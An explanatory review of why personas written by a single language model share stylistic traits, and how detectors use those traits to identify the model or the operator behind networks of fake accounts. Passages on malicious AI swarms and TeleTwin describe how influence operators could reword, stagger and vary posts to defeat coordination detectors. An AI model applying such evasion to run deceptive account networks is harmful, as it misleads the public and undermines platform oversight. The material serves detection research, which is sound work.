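# Traits shared by personas that one language model generates, and what they reveal to detectors

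## How one language model speaks as many people

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. One model can write in the voice of many invented people, which researchers call personas. Suppose an operator (the person or organisation that runs a set of accounts) writes forty short biographies, including a retired nurse in Leeds, a crypto trader, and a father of three who is angry about parking fees. The operator gives each biography to the same model and posts the output under forty names. The same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, produced every post, though a reader sees what look like forty strangers.

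Social scientists use such personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, and companies use them to test products, so both need to know how much the personas really differ. Platforms and investigators care because similarities between the personas might help them detect the accounts.

### From prediction to persona

Developers first create a base model by training it on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author with a large cast of characters, because to continue a forum thread well, the model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and writing styles.

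A persona prompt uses this ability. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built small social networks of up to forty AI agents, with personas taken from Moltbook, a social platform for such agents. Each agent's standing instructions held a display name, a self-written bio and up to five earlier posts of about 500 characters each. One persona was an analyst of the "agent economy" with a passion for platform economics. Before each turn, the agent also received a recap of its recent activity and a one-line reminder of its voice. The model takes all of this as input text, which doesn't change its weights.

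At every step the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt gives different posts on different runs. A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, and one above 1 gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Users cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores, and OpenRouter reports the same for Claude Opus 4.7.

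Post-training turns the base model, a predictor of text, into an assistant that follows instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. The resulting character is the Assistant, the helpful voice that a user meets when the prompt names no persona.

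### Why the forty voices share traits

Every post by every persona is a draw from one conditional distribution:

$$p_\theta(\text{text}\mid\text{persona},\text{context})=\prod_t p_\theta(\text{token}_t\mid\text{persona},\text{context},\text{earlier tokens})$$

The biography appears only in the condition, to the right of the bar. Replacing the nurse's biography with the trader's changes the condition but not the weights $\theta$, which turn conditions into probabilities, so the same model writes for both personas.

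Shared weights do not by themselves prove shared traits. A perfect mimic would produce forty distributions as different as those of forty real people, and nobody could tell from the text that one model had written it all. How much the personas have in common depends on how much of the writing the condition changes. A biography fixes an occupation, a town and perhaps some opinions, but it rarely covers how often the person hedges (softens a claim with wording such as "it could be argued") or which example comes to mind first. The model fills those gaps with the same defaults for all forty personas.

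Even with profiles of 10,000 to 30,000 characters, *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) found that the model's identity marked the output more strongly than the persona did. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that the behaviour of assigned personas clusters where that of real people varies, which they call "persona collapse". Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, also warn that varied personas do not guarantee varied behaviour.

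### How post-training can narrow the output

Preference training attaches a reward $r(y)$ to each text $y$, a number that stands for how much people would like it. If developers maximised reward alone, the ideal model would put all its probability on the single best-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$:

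$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution re-weights the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Physicists call $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through control theory and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

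The formula holds for each prompt separately, so for each persona separately. But one scoring model supplies the reward for all of them. If it favours, say, polite and balanced paragraphs whoever is supposed to be speaking, then the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ tilts all forty distributions the same way. (A reward for staying in character would tilt them apart.)

The tilt can be steep because $\beta$ is small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers equal chances, the trained model would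 produce A 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it moves the model in this direction.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a more specific suspicion. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may reward typical text for being typical. The paper models this typicality bias as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

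plus a noise term. The first part is the text's real quality, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality, for which the reference model's own log-probability serves as the measure. Put this reward into the solution above and the typicality part becomes a power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

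Whenever $\alpha$ is positive the power exceeds 1, and among texts of equal quality the likely ones gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose a post can open in three equally good ways, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha=\beta$, so each probability is squared. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If forty personas write one post each, the most likely opening now appears in about 31 posts instead of 24, and the chance that two personas open the same way rises from 46% to 65%.

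A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues liken the effect to temperature, but the comparison is only approximate. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that a power over whole texts differs from the same power applied token by token, because the first depends on everything that could follow. Suppose two first words are equally likely, and one leads to a single stock continuation while the other leads to ten equally likely ones. Squaring token by token leaves the first words at even odds, while squaring whole texts gives the word with the stock continuation a 91% share. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would undo token-by-token squaring, but in the model sharpened over whole texts it lowers that share only to about 76%.

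### How far typicality bias explains the narrowing

The mathematics is sound, but it is uncertain whether raters have this bias and how much of the lost variety it explains. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 or 0.65 ± 0.07, depending on the base model.

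That is good evidence of a positive $\alpha$ and weaker evidence of a preference for typical text in itself. Correctness is only one part of quality, so a clear, well-ordered answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and its advantage would show up as bias in this test. The 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula, because the estimate uses log-likelihood per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of a hundred tokens, the matching weight is a hundredth as large.

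A bigger problem for typicality bias as the main cause is that variety falls before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems from Tulu 3, an open model family with a saved version from each stage of training. They used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, and scored variety higher when a model's answers lay further apart. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after DPO, the preference-training stage. About 70% of the drop therefore came before any preference training, and a bias in preference ratings cannot explain that part.

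*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 along separate training routes and measured the variety of its outputs on 15 tasks. The version trained to reason step by step, whose fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in DPO. The general instruction-following version, trained on more varied data, lost 38% and then 23%. A group of versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly without human preferences, kept 93%.

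The outputs narrowed far more in meaning than in wording. On creative writing, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Forty posts could therefore use different words and still make much the same point.

Other findings do not fully agree with these. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO destroyed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can produce too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which causes it whatever the raters prefer. Some shared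 habits simply come from repeated material in the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model.

So typicality bias probably contributes, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause. The make-up of the training data is at least as plausible a candidate.

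Post-training can also make a model worse at following a persona prompt, which may be the more serious effect for the operator of forty accounts. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when prompted to, mostly because they no longer identified which answer belonged to it. This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training has many aims, so the size of the effect in deployed models is still unknown.

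### The Assistant as the default voice

If post-training builds one default character, other personas might be close to it or far from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped those distances inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, recorded its activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing text) and averaged them into a profile for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the profiles differed most had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end.

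Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction in the one base model they could check. Post-training seems to select a position in a space of personas that the base model already has, and they conclude that it holds the model there only loosely.

The map suggests that some personas are much further from the default than others, and an experiment on text supports this. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a Llama model summarised news articles under various personas, and the same model without a persona then judged whether it had written each summary. Its average probability of answering "Me" ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate. Operators who want believable accounts mostly invent ordinary personas like the librarian. I would not read too much into the pirate's low score, because an outside classifier might still identify text that the model fails to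 recognise as its own.

### Three questions that likeness might answer

Investigators can bring these shared traits to bear on three different questions, and public discussion often runs them together.

Asking whether a text is AI-generated means comparing model output with human writing. A positive answer does not prove coordination, because many honest users let a model polish their posts.

To identify which model wrote a text, detectors compare models using what researchers call a model signature, the measurable traits that set one model's output apart. Identifying the model with certainty still leaves many possible users, because text from all of them carries the same signature.

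Showing that accounts share an operator requires evidence that separates one user of a model from another, because two strangers can use the same model. One operator can also use several models, or run dozens of accounts by hand. *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* (2016) addressed this problem without any AI-generated text, linking Twitter accounts that belonged to the same user by comparing their profiles.

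*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) used one model to build 17 personas from the writings of real people. Personas that a classifier could easily identify from their answers were not reliably easier or harder for a classifier to tell apart from the real people they were based on.

### How researchers score the answers

A typical test turns each text into an embedding, or into counts of words and phrases, and trains a classifier to predict a label from those numbers. Researchers then measure the classifier's accuracy on texts not used in training. That accuracy means little without comparing it to random guessing, which would be right 5.9% of the time with 17 equally common personas.

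In Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment, a classifier that used wording identified the model behind a text 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. Chance was about 2.3% for the persona, so the wording gave clear evidence of the persona. Guessing among five equally common models would be right 20% of the time. Multiples of chance can mislead, because the persona result is 14 times chance and the model result less than five times, yet the model was far easier to identify.

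Detectors of AI text usually output a score instead of a label, and researchers often summarise their performance with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Suppose two AI texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The AI text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

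The AUC does not depend on how rare the target is, but rarity can decide whether a detector is useful in practice. The classifier in *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* was expected to catch over 80% of the account pairs that belonged to one user and to flag under 2% of the others. If one operator runs forty of a thousand accounts and unconnected people run the rest, a classifier with rates of exactly 80% and 2% would catch 624 of the operator's 780 pairs, but it would also flag nearly 10,000 other pairs.

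## Three views of what a shared model gives away

The accuracy of a detector that compares pairs of accounts depends on the traits it compares, and researchers disagree about which traits to trust. Some expect every persona to carry traces of the model, so that the text reveals the network (the signature view). Others think that an operator who asks the model for variety will get it (the disguise view). A third group accepts that the signature may be real but thinks it identifies only a model that millions use, so they look for the operator in behaviour and records (the operator view). Much of the research behind these views was not about fake accounts, and some researchers hold more than one view.

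### The model shows through every persona

When an operator adds a forty-first biography, the same model writes for it as for the other forty. Xiao and colleagues found that larger sets of personas did not make simulated populations as varied as real ones, and they call this collapse in variety "a property of the model rather than of the sample size". Because switching off one model's step-by-step reasoning changed little, they suggest that the cause lies in the weights. Longer biographies may not help much either. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), more elaborate personas barely changed how closely a model's moral judgements matched people's.

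Disguising a model well is also hard for the operator. Every writer has hundreds of small habits, such as how long their sentences run or how readily they concede a point. Operators can give instructions only about the habits they have noticed, while a classifier can weigh thousands of features that no reader would spot. Operators also have to rely on the model to hide its own habits. In Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment, the classifier could still recognise the model from the wording when the persona was not in the classifier's training data.

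Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models kept repeating themselves on open-ended requests, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. An earlier wording of the paper called for solutions at the level of training. The current wording is milder and treats training as "another crucial component" of the remedy, alongside sampling.

Their other main finding, that different models also gave similar answers, poses a problem for the signature view. The more models converge, the harder it becomes to tell which of them wrote a text, even if it remains easy to tell that a machine did. Convergence can't be complete, since Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier could easily tell five models apart. Models may share many ideas but phrase them differently.

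None of these three teams studied deception or tested anyone who was trying to hide, so applying their results to an operator who tries to avoid detection is an inference. Roytburg and Ippolito wanted to know which agents attract replies in a simulated network. Xiao and colleagues asked whether personas can stand in for human populations, and they tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Jiang and colleagues used ordinary requests with no personas.

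If the signature view is right, a classifier trained on posts by the nurse and the crypto trader should recognise that the same model wrote the angry father's posts, even though it was not trained on them. The forty accounts should agree with one another more than forty real people with the same biographies would. They should also share mistakes and gaps in knowledge that their biographies do not explain. Most importantly, some of these traits should remain when the model is told to write differently.

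### Variety is available on request

Many measurements of how similar the personas are come from researchers who gave the model a simple prompt and used its output unchanged, but an operator trying to avoid detection would prompt it differently.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, supply the argument, although their subject is creativity and their prompting experiment used metaphors. They object that answers to the same question resemble each other whoever writes them, because they share a topic and a format, so a similarity score means little without a fair comparison. They also point out that a plain request already produces unusual answers, though rarely. If so, the model doesn't need retraining to produce more of them, and rewording the request did raise the measured variety. They concede that some excess similarity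 remained under their stricter comparison, and that rewording did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, reason along similar lines about politics. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content,
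- adapt in real time to people and platforms,
- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

The paper's argument starts from the limits of human labour. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran an influence operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper takes the case as evidence that such work is slow and expensive when people do it, though it does not blame technology alone for the poor results. Language models remove much of the cost. They also let one operator run thousands of personas that adapt locally and contact a central controller only occasionally, which leaves fewer commands to trace.

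Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour so similar that independent people would be unlikely to produce it. Older bots were easy to detect because they copied and pasted text on fixed schedules. Agents that each write their own text, in the slang of the community they have joined, are harder to detect because they lack that kind of similarity.

This is a strong argument against detectors that look for copies, but forty posts can differ in topic, tone and length and still share a model signature, such as some habit of phrasing. More variety is therefore weak evidence that the signature has gone. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also expect swarms to test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones. If swarms did this, their accounts would grow more alike again, at least in what they say.

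*Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared posts from influence operations in 2016 and 2024. In 2016, posts with the same meaning had nearly identical wording, mostly because accounts were retweeting. In 2024, posts still shared a meaning but much less wording. The disguise view predicts that change in wording, but a detector could still use the shared meaning. The study infers AI use partly from this pattern, so it cannot independently show that a model caused the change.

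*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The paper describes four levels of AI use. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct sets of synthetic personas. At the third, a campaign's agents adapt with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper regards as speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. The operator of forty accounts is at the second level, where producing varied text requires no autonomy.

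The same paper, which concerns Africa, also gives a reason to doubt that a persona can be completely disguised. Models make more factual and cultural errors about places and languages that their training data cover poorly, and these errors can expose a persona. Instructing a model to write differently does not supply the missing knowledge, although a local collaborator could. The same shortage of data also makes automated detectors worse in those languages.

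If the disguise view is right, personas should become much less alike when an operator asks for variety, and a detector that works on a model's ordinary output should then fail. Investigators should mostly catch networks run by careless operators. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist who co-wrote the first swarm paper, told Salon in 2026 that the programmers of a network his team had exposed were sloppy, and that better programmers probably escaped detection. His claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the undetected networks.

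### A signature leads to a model, not to its user

Even a signature that no prompt could remove would appear in the posts of everyone who uses the model, so a match between two accounts may add little evidence that one operator runs both. Suppose a fifth of a platform's accounts write with a certain model. Two unrelated accounts will both use it one time in 25. If one operator runs both accounts with a single model, and is as likely as anyone else to choose this one, both will use it one time in five. Finding the model behind both accounts therefore multiplies the odds of a common operator by five, and the multiplier would be smaller for a more popular model. In the earlier example of forty accounts among a thousand, the odds that a random pair belongs to the operator start at about 1 to 640, and this evidence raises them only to about 1 to 128.

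The problem is clearest on Moltbook, where all the agents are AI, so proof that a machine wrote the posts would not help identify agents with a common operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched for such agents there by checking for identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differed only in a number at the end, and agents that replied to themselves. These signs suggest a common operator but don't prove one, since two strangers might run their agents on the same schedule.

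Detectors can also use platform records. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, argues that an operator can rewrite every post with almost no effort but cannot edit the platform's record of when an account opened or how it gained followers. Rewriting posts therefore cannot affect a classifier that uses only such records. However, Katyal's classifier separates bots from people one account at a time, so its value for linking accounts is again an inference. Katyal also grants that the argument does not cover stolen accounts or "sleeper" accounts, which build up an ordinary history over years.

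Menczer expects a shared aim to show in the timing of posts, in how accounts move through a network and in where their stories lead, even when the accounts look different. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that accounts can write in different voices and join a conversation at different moments while promoting the same story, and that researchers should therefore study the group over time. *IO Factory* presents a simulator of influence campaigns, but its experiments do not test whether a detector can find them.

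Schroeder, Cha and colleagues reach a similar position. They argue that swarms can vary their text, and they recommend that platforms monitor for unusual coordination and strengthen proof of where accounts come from. They don't expect this to stop every attack, because operators may learn to imitate real grassroots movements, which also act in bursts. They aim to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

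A company that hosts a model might have the most direct evidence, if it has records of one customer making the requests for all forty personas. Such records exist only when the operator uses a hosted model. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political posts for personas, and no outside provider would have a log of those.

If the operator view is right, two strangers who use the same model to write about the same subject should produce text about as similar as that of two accounts under one operator. Links based on behaviour should survive rewriting, and text should add little to them. The operator's own style of instruction may be an exception. If all forty biographies follow one template, the posts may share traits that other users of the model do not produce, and the text would then reveal something about the operator.

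### Where the views part

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested parts of all three views. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. They then inserted campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once the campaign messages were reworded, staggered or stripped of links. Comparing messages by meaning, across languages, found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones, and it produced more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others.

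This result supports the disguise view, but it supports the operator view less than one might expect, because synchronised posting, a behavioural signal, also failed. Richer behavioural evidence may do better.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote for every channel. Its ordinary messages were about 40 times more homogeneous in meaning than real ones, as the signature view predicts, but the simulation also focused too much on the conflict, which would make any set of messages more alike. Every detector failed in the simulation because a campaign's messages cannot stand out for their similarity when the messages around them are just as similar. Real platforms may come to resemble this simulation as honest users let models write more of their messages.

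The simplest dispute is over wording, and whether a classifier can recognise the model more easily than the persona when one model writes for many personas. Opinions must also be compared with those of real people who fit the same biographies, since a nurse and a trader may agree about parking fees without any help from a model. Knowledge and errors might be harder to disguise than style, but a mistake shared by forty accounts may also appear in the posts of unrelated people who asked the same model.

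The signature and disguise views disagree most directly about prompting. A fair test has to run a detector on text from an operator who asked the model for variety, because an increase in measured variety does not show whether the model is still recognisable.

Pooling, which combines evidence from many messages, helps identify the model only if the disguise leaves some trace of it. A hundred posts could then make clear a trace that is faint in each one. On the operator view, pooling can make investigators more certain which model was used without helping them identify the person who used it.

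The choice of comparison group matters most when going from identifying the model to identifying the operator. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes stylistic "fingerprints" in content from the network-wide signals that reveal a campaign. It also recommends testing bot detectors against genuine users who post as often as bots do, since a random sample of users makes the task look too easy. The equivalent test for the forty accounts would compare them with unrelated people who use the same model to write about the same subjects.

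## Whether the model or the persona marks the wording more

To separate the model's influence on wording from the persona's, researchers have to run the same persona on several models and the same model with several personas, then test whether the text reveals the model, the persona or both. Comparing one post by a nurse persona with one by a crypto trader persona is not enough, because any differences may come from their biographies and any similarities from a shared topic, such as parking fees.

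### One persona on several models

Roytburg and Ippolito built their simulated networks from five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), each from a different developer: Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Each network had 20, 30 or 40 agents, divided equally among two, three or four of the models. Each persona stayed with one model during a run, but the researchers rotated the assignments between runs, so a persona that ran on Qwen in one network could run on Gemma in another. The prompt never included the model's name.

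The networks produced 145,090 posts and comments, each with a known model and a known persona. The researchers trained one classifier to identify the model and another to identify the persona, both using counts of words and characters.

### How phrase counts become a guess

The model classifier had up to 40,000 word features (single words and pairs of neighbouring words) and up to 40,000 character features (sequences of three to five characters). The word features left out very common English words such as "the". Character sequences pick up smaller habits, such as contractions and word endings. For each post, the software takes five steps:

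1. It counts each feature and dampens repeats, so that $n$ occurrences count as $1+\ln n$.
2. It multiplies the result by a rarity weight, which is higher for features that occur in few posts.
3. It rescales the numbers so that their squares sum to 1, which stops long posts from outweighing short ones.
4. For each candidate model, it multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score.
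5. It converts the scores into probabilities.

The first three steps are a standard method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The last two are logistic regression. If $x$ is the list of numbers for a post and $w_m$ the list of weights for model $m$, then

$$P(m\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_m\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot x}}$$

apart from a constant that the method usually adds to each score.

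Suppose we have two candidate models, A and B, and a post contains "let's build" twice and "resonates deeply" once. The rarity weights and learned weights in this example are invented.

| Phrase | Damped count | Rarity weight | Product | Rescaled | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| let's build | 1.69 | 3 | 5.08 | 0.79 | 3 | −1 |
| resonates deeply | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.62 | −1 | 3 |

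Model A's score is $3\times0.79-0.62$, or about 1.74, and model B's is about 1.07. The formula turns these into a 66% probability for A and 34% for B. The result is uncertain when two phrases favor different models, but a real post contains hundreds of features, and many that each slightly favor the same model can add up to near certainty.

The classifier learns from posts labelled with their author. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct author, and penalises large weights so that no single phrase dominates. Roytburg and Ippolito split the posts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

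### The model is easier to name than the persona

The classifier named the model correctly 92% of the time, and its accuracy hardly depended on knowing the persona. When the researchers trained it on some personas and tested it on others, it was right 90% of the time. The 90% figure matters more to an investigator, who will rarely have labelled posts from a newly discovered account.

The 33% accuracy for personas and the 92% for models are hard to compare directly, because there were 43 personas to choose from and only five models. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying one of five equally common models takes 2.3 bits, and identifying one of 43 personas takes 5.4. Fano's inequality gives the least information that guesses of a given accuracy can contain. This is about 1.8 bits for the model, or 76% of the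 total, and about 0.9 bits for the persona, or 16%. Both figures are minimums, since even a wrong guess can narrow the possibilities, but the gap between them is wide.

Roytburg and Ippolito also ran a nearest-neighbour test. They averaged the TF-IDF numbers of all the posts from each combination of model and persona, then found which other average was most similar. They compared averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have no features in common. In 92% of cases, the nearest average came from the same model with a different persona. For example, Gemma's posts as the platform analyst were usually closer to its posts as another persona than to Qwen's posts as the analyst.

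This test is biased toward the model. If all 43 personas ran on all five models, each average would have 42 possible neighbours from the same model and only four from the same persona. A neighbour picked at random would come from the same model 20% of the time and from the same persona 2% of the time. The result is still far above 20%, but it does not show that two personas on one model are typically closer than one persona on two models.

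The personas could still be told apart, however. The researchers trained a separate persona classifier on each model's posts, and all five did far better than chance. The table gives those results in its fourth column, after the share of each model's posts that the model classifier identified correctly.

| Model | Model named, known personas | Model named, new personas | Persona named within this model | Characteristic phrases |
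|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 97% | 34% | merkle root, audit trail, tamper evident |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 94% | 51% | you're just, stop trying, just fancy |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 87% | 22% | let's build, let's make, here's twist |
| Magistral-Small | 88% | 85% | 43% | ah user, alright listen, strikes chord |
| GLM-4-32B | 85% | 84% | 31% | beautifully captures, resonates deeply, aligns perfectly |

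Gemma was one of the two easiest models to identify, and its personas were also the easiest to tell apart. A text can therefore have both a strong model signature and a distinct persona.

To find the characteristic phrases, the researchers compared how often each pair of words occurred in one model's posts and in everyone else's. They corrected for rare phrases, which could otherwise top the list by chance. The results resemble registers of speech. GLM-4's phrases are effusive, Gemma's are dismissive, and Qwen's often propose building things. The phrases for gpt-oss are less convincing as evidence of style. "Merkle root", for example, is a term from cryptography, and Roytburg and Ippolito acknowledge that such phrases partly reflect the model's topics.

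### Style and subject

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers combined each agent's posts and converted them into several kinds of embedding, which helps to separate style from subject. A classifier using StyleDistance, an embedding designed to represent style and ignore subject, identified the model 76% of the time and the persona only 22%. With an embedding that represents general meaning, accuracy was 83% for the persona and 79% for the model. The model therefore seems to affect mostly the style of the posts, and the persona mostly their subject matter. If all forty accounts post about the same parking fees, much of what distinguishes the personas may disappear while the model's style remains.

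Some personas stand out more than others even when the subject is fixed. *Back in Style* (2026) compared customer-service conversations in which models played different types of customer. When GPT-5-mini played an anxious inquirer, the conversations had an average similarity of 0.65 to one another and 0.48 to those of other personas, a gap of 0.17. The gap for a methodical researcher was 0.12, and with the older GPT-4o-mini it was only 0.07.

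Other AI systems respond to these differences in wording. In Roytburg and Ippolito's networks of four models, an agent's model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and its persona 5.6%. Once the researchers accounted for the length and style of posts, neither explained much more. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrote complaints in the voices of many personas, and an automated decision system scored the results. The choice of rewriting model accounted for about half of the variation in a single complaint's scores, and persona effects that held for both models accounted for about 1.6%. Because the facts of each complaint were fixed, the personas had less to change than they would in a free post.

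The personas in Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment limit how far the result extends to accounts that pose as people. They came from agents on Moltbook, so AI had probably written many of the bios and sample posts. Real people may write more distinctively, which would give a model more to copy, but *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models still struggle to reproduce everyday authors' personal styles. The five models in the experiment are also mid-sized, with 20 to 32 billion weights, and a stronger model might follow a persona more closely.

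### Where in the text the signature sits

Larger commercial models also have signatures, at least when they write without a persona. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each, and it identified the right model 97.1% of the time. A phrase-counting classifier like the one in the example above was right 85.5% of the time.

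To locate the signature, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
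| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so a model's choice of words accounts for much of its signature. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The paraphrases were still easy to identify, which suggests that models also differ in what they choose to mention. However, the classifier had trained on paraphrases, so this result is limited evidence about disguise. A detector trained only on ordinary answers might do worse.

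Some of these signals would be weak in social media posts. The first token alone identified the model about half the time, but an opening like "Certainly!" is a reply to a user's request, and a persona such as an angry father posting about parking has little reason to write it. Few people put headings in such posts either.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how well classifiers could identify which of eight models wrote an answer. The models came from different families and included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A classifier that used words and character sequences was right 80% of the time, compared with 61% for statistics on grammar and vocabulary and 52% for layout and structure. When the researchers removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation and the opening and closing words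 of each answer, accuracy from layout and structure fell to 26%, but accuracy from words and character sequences fell only to 68%.

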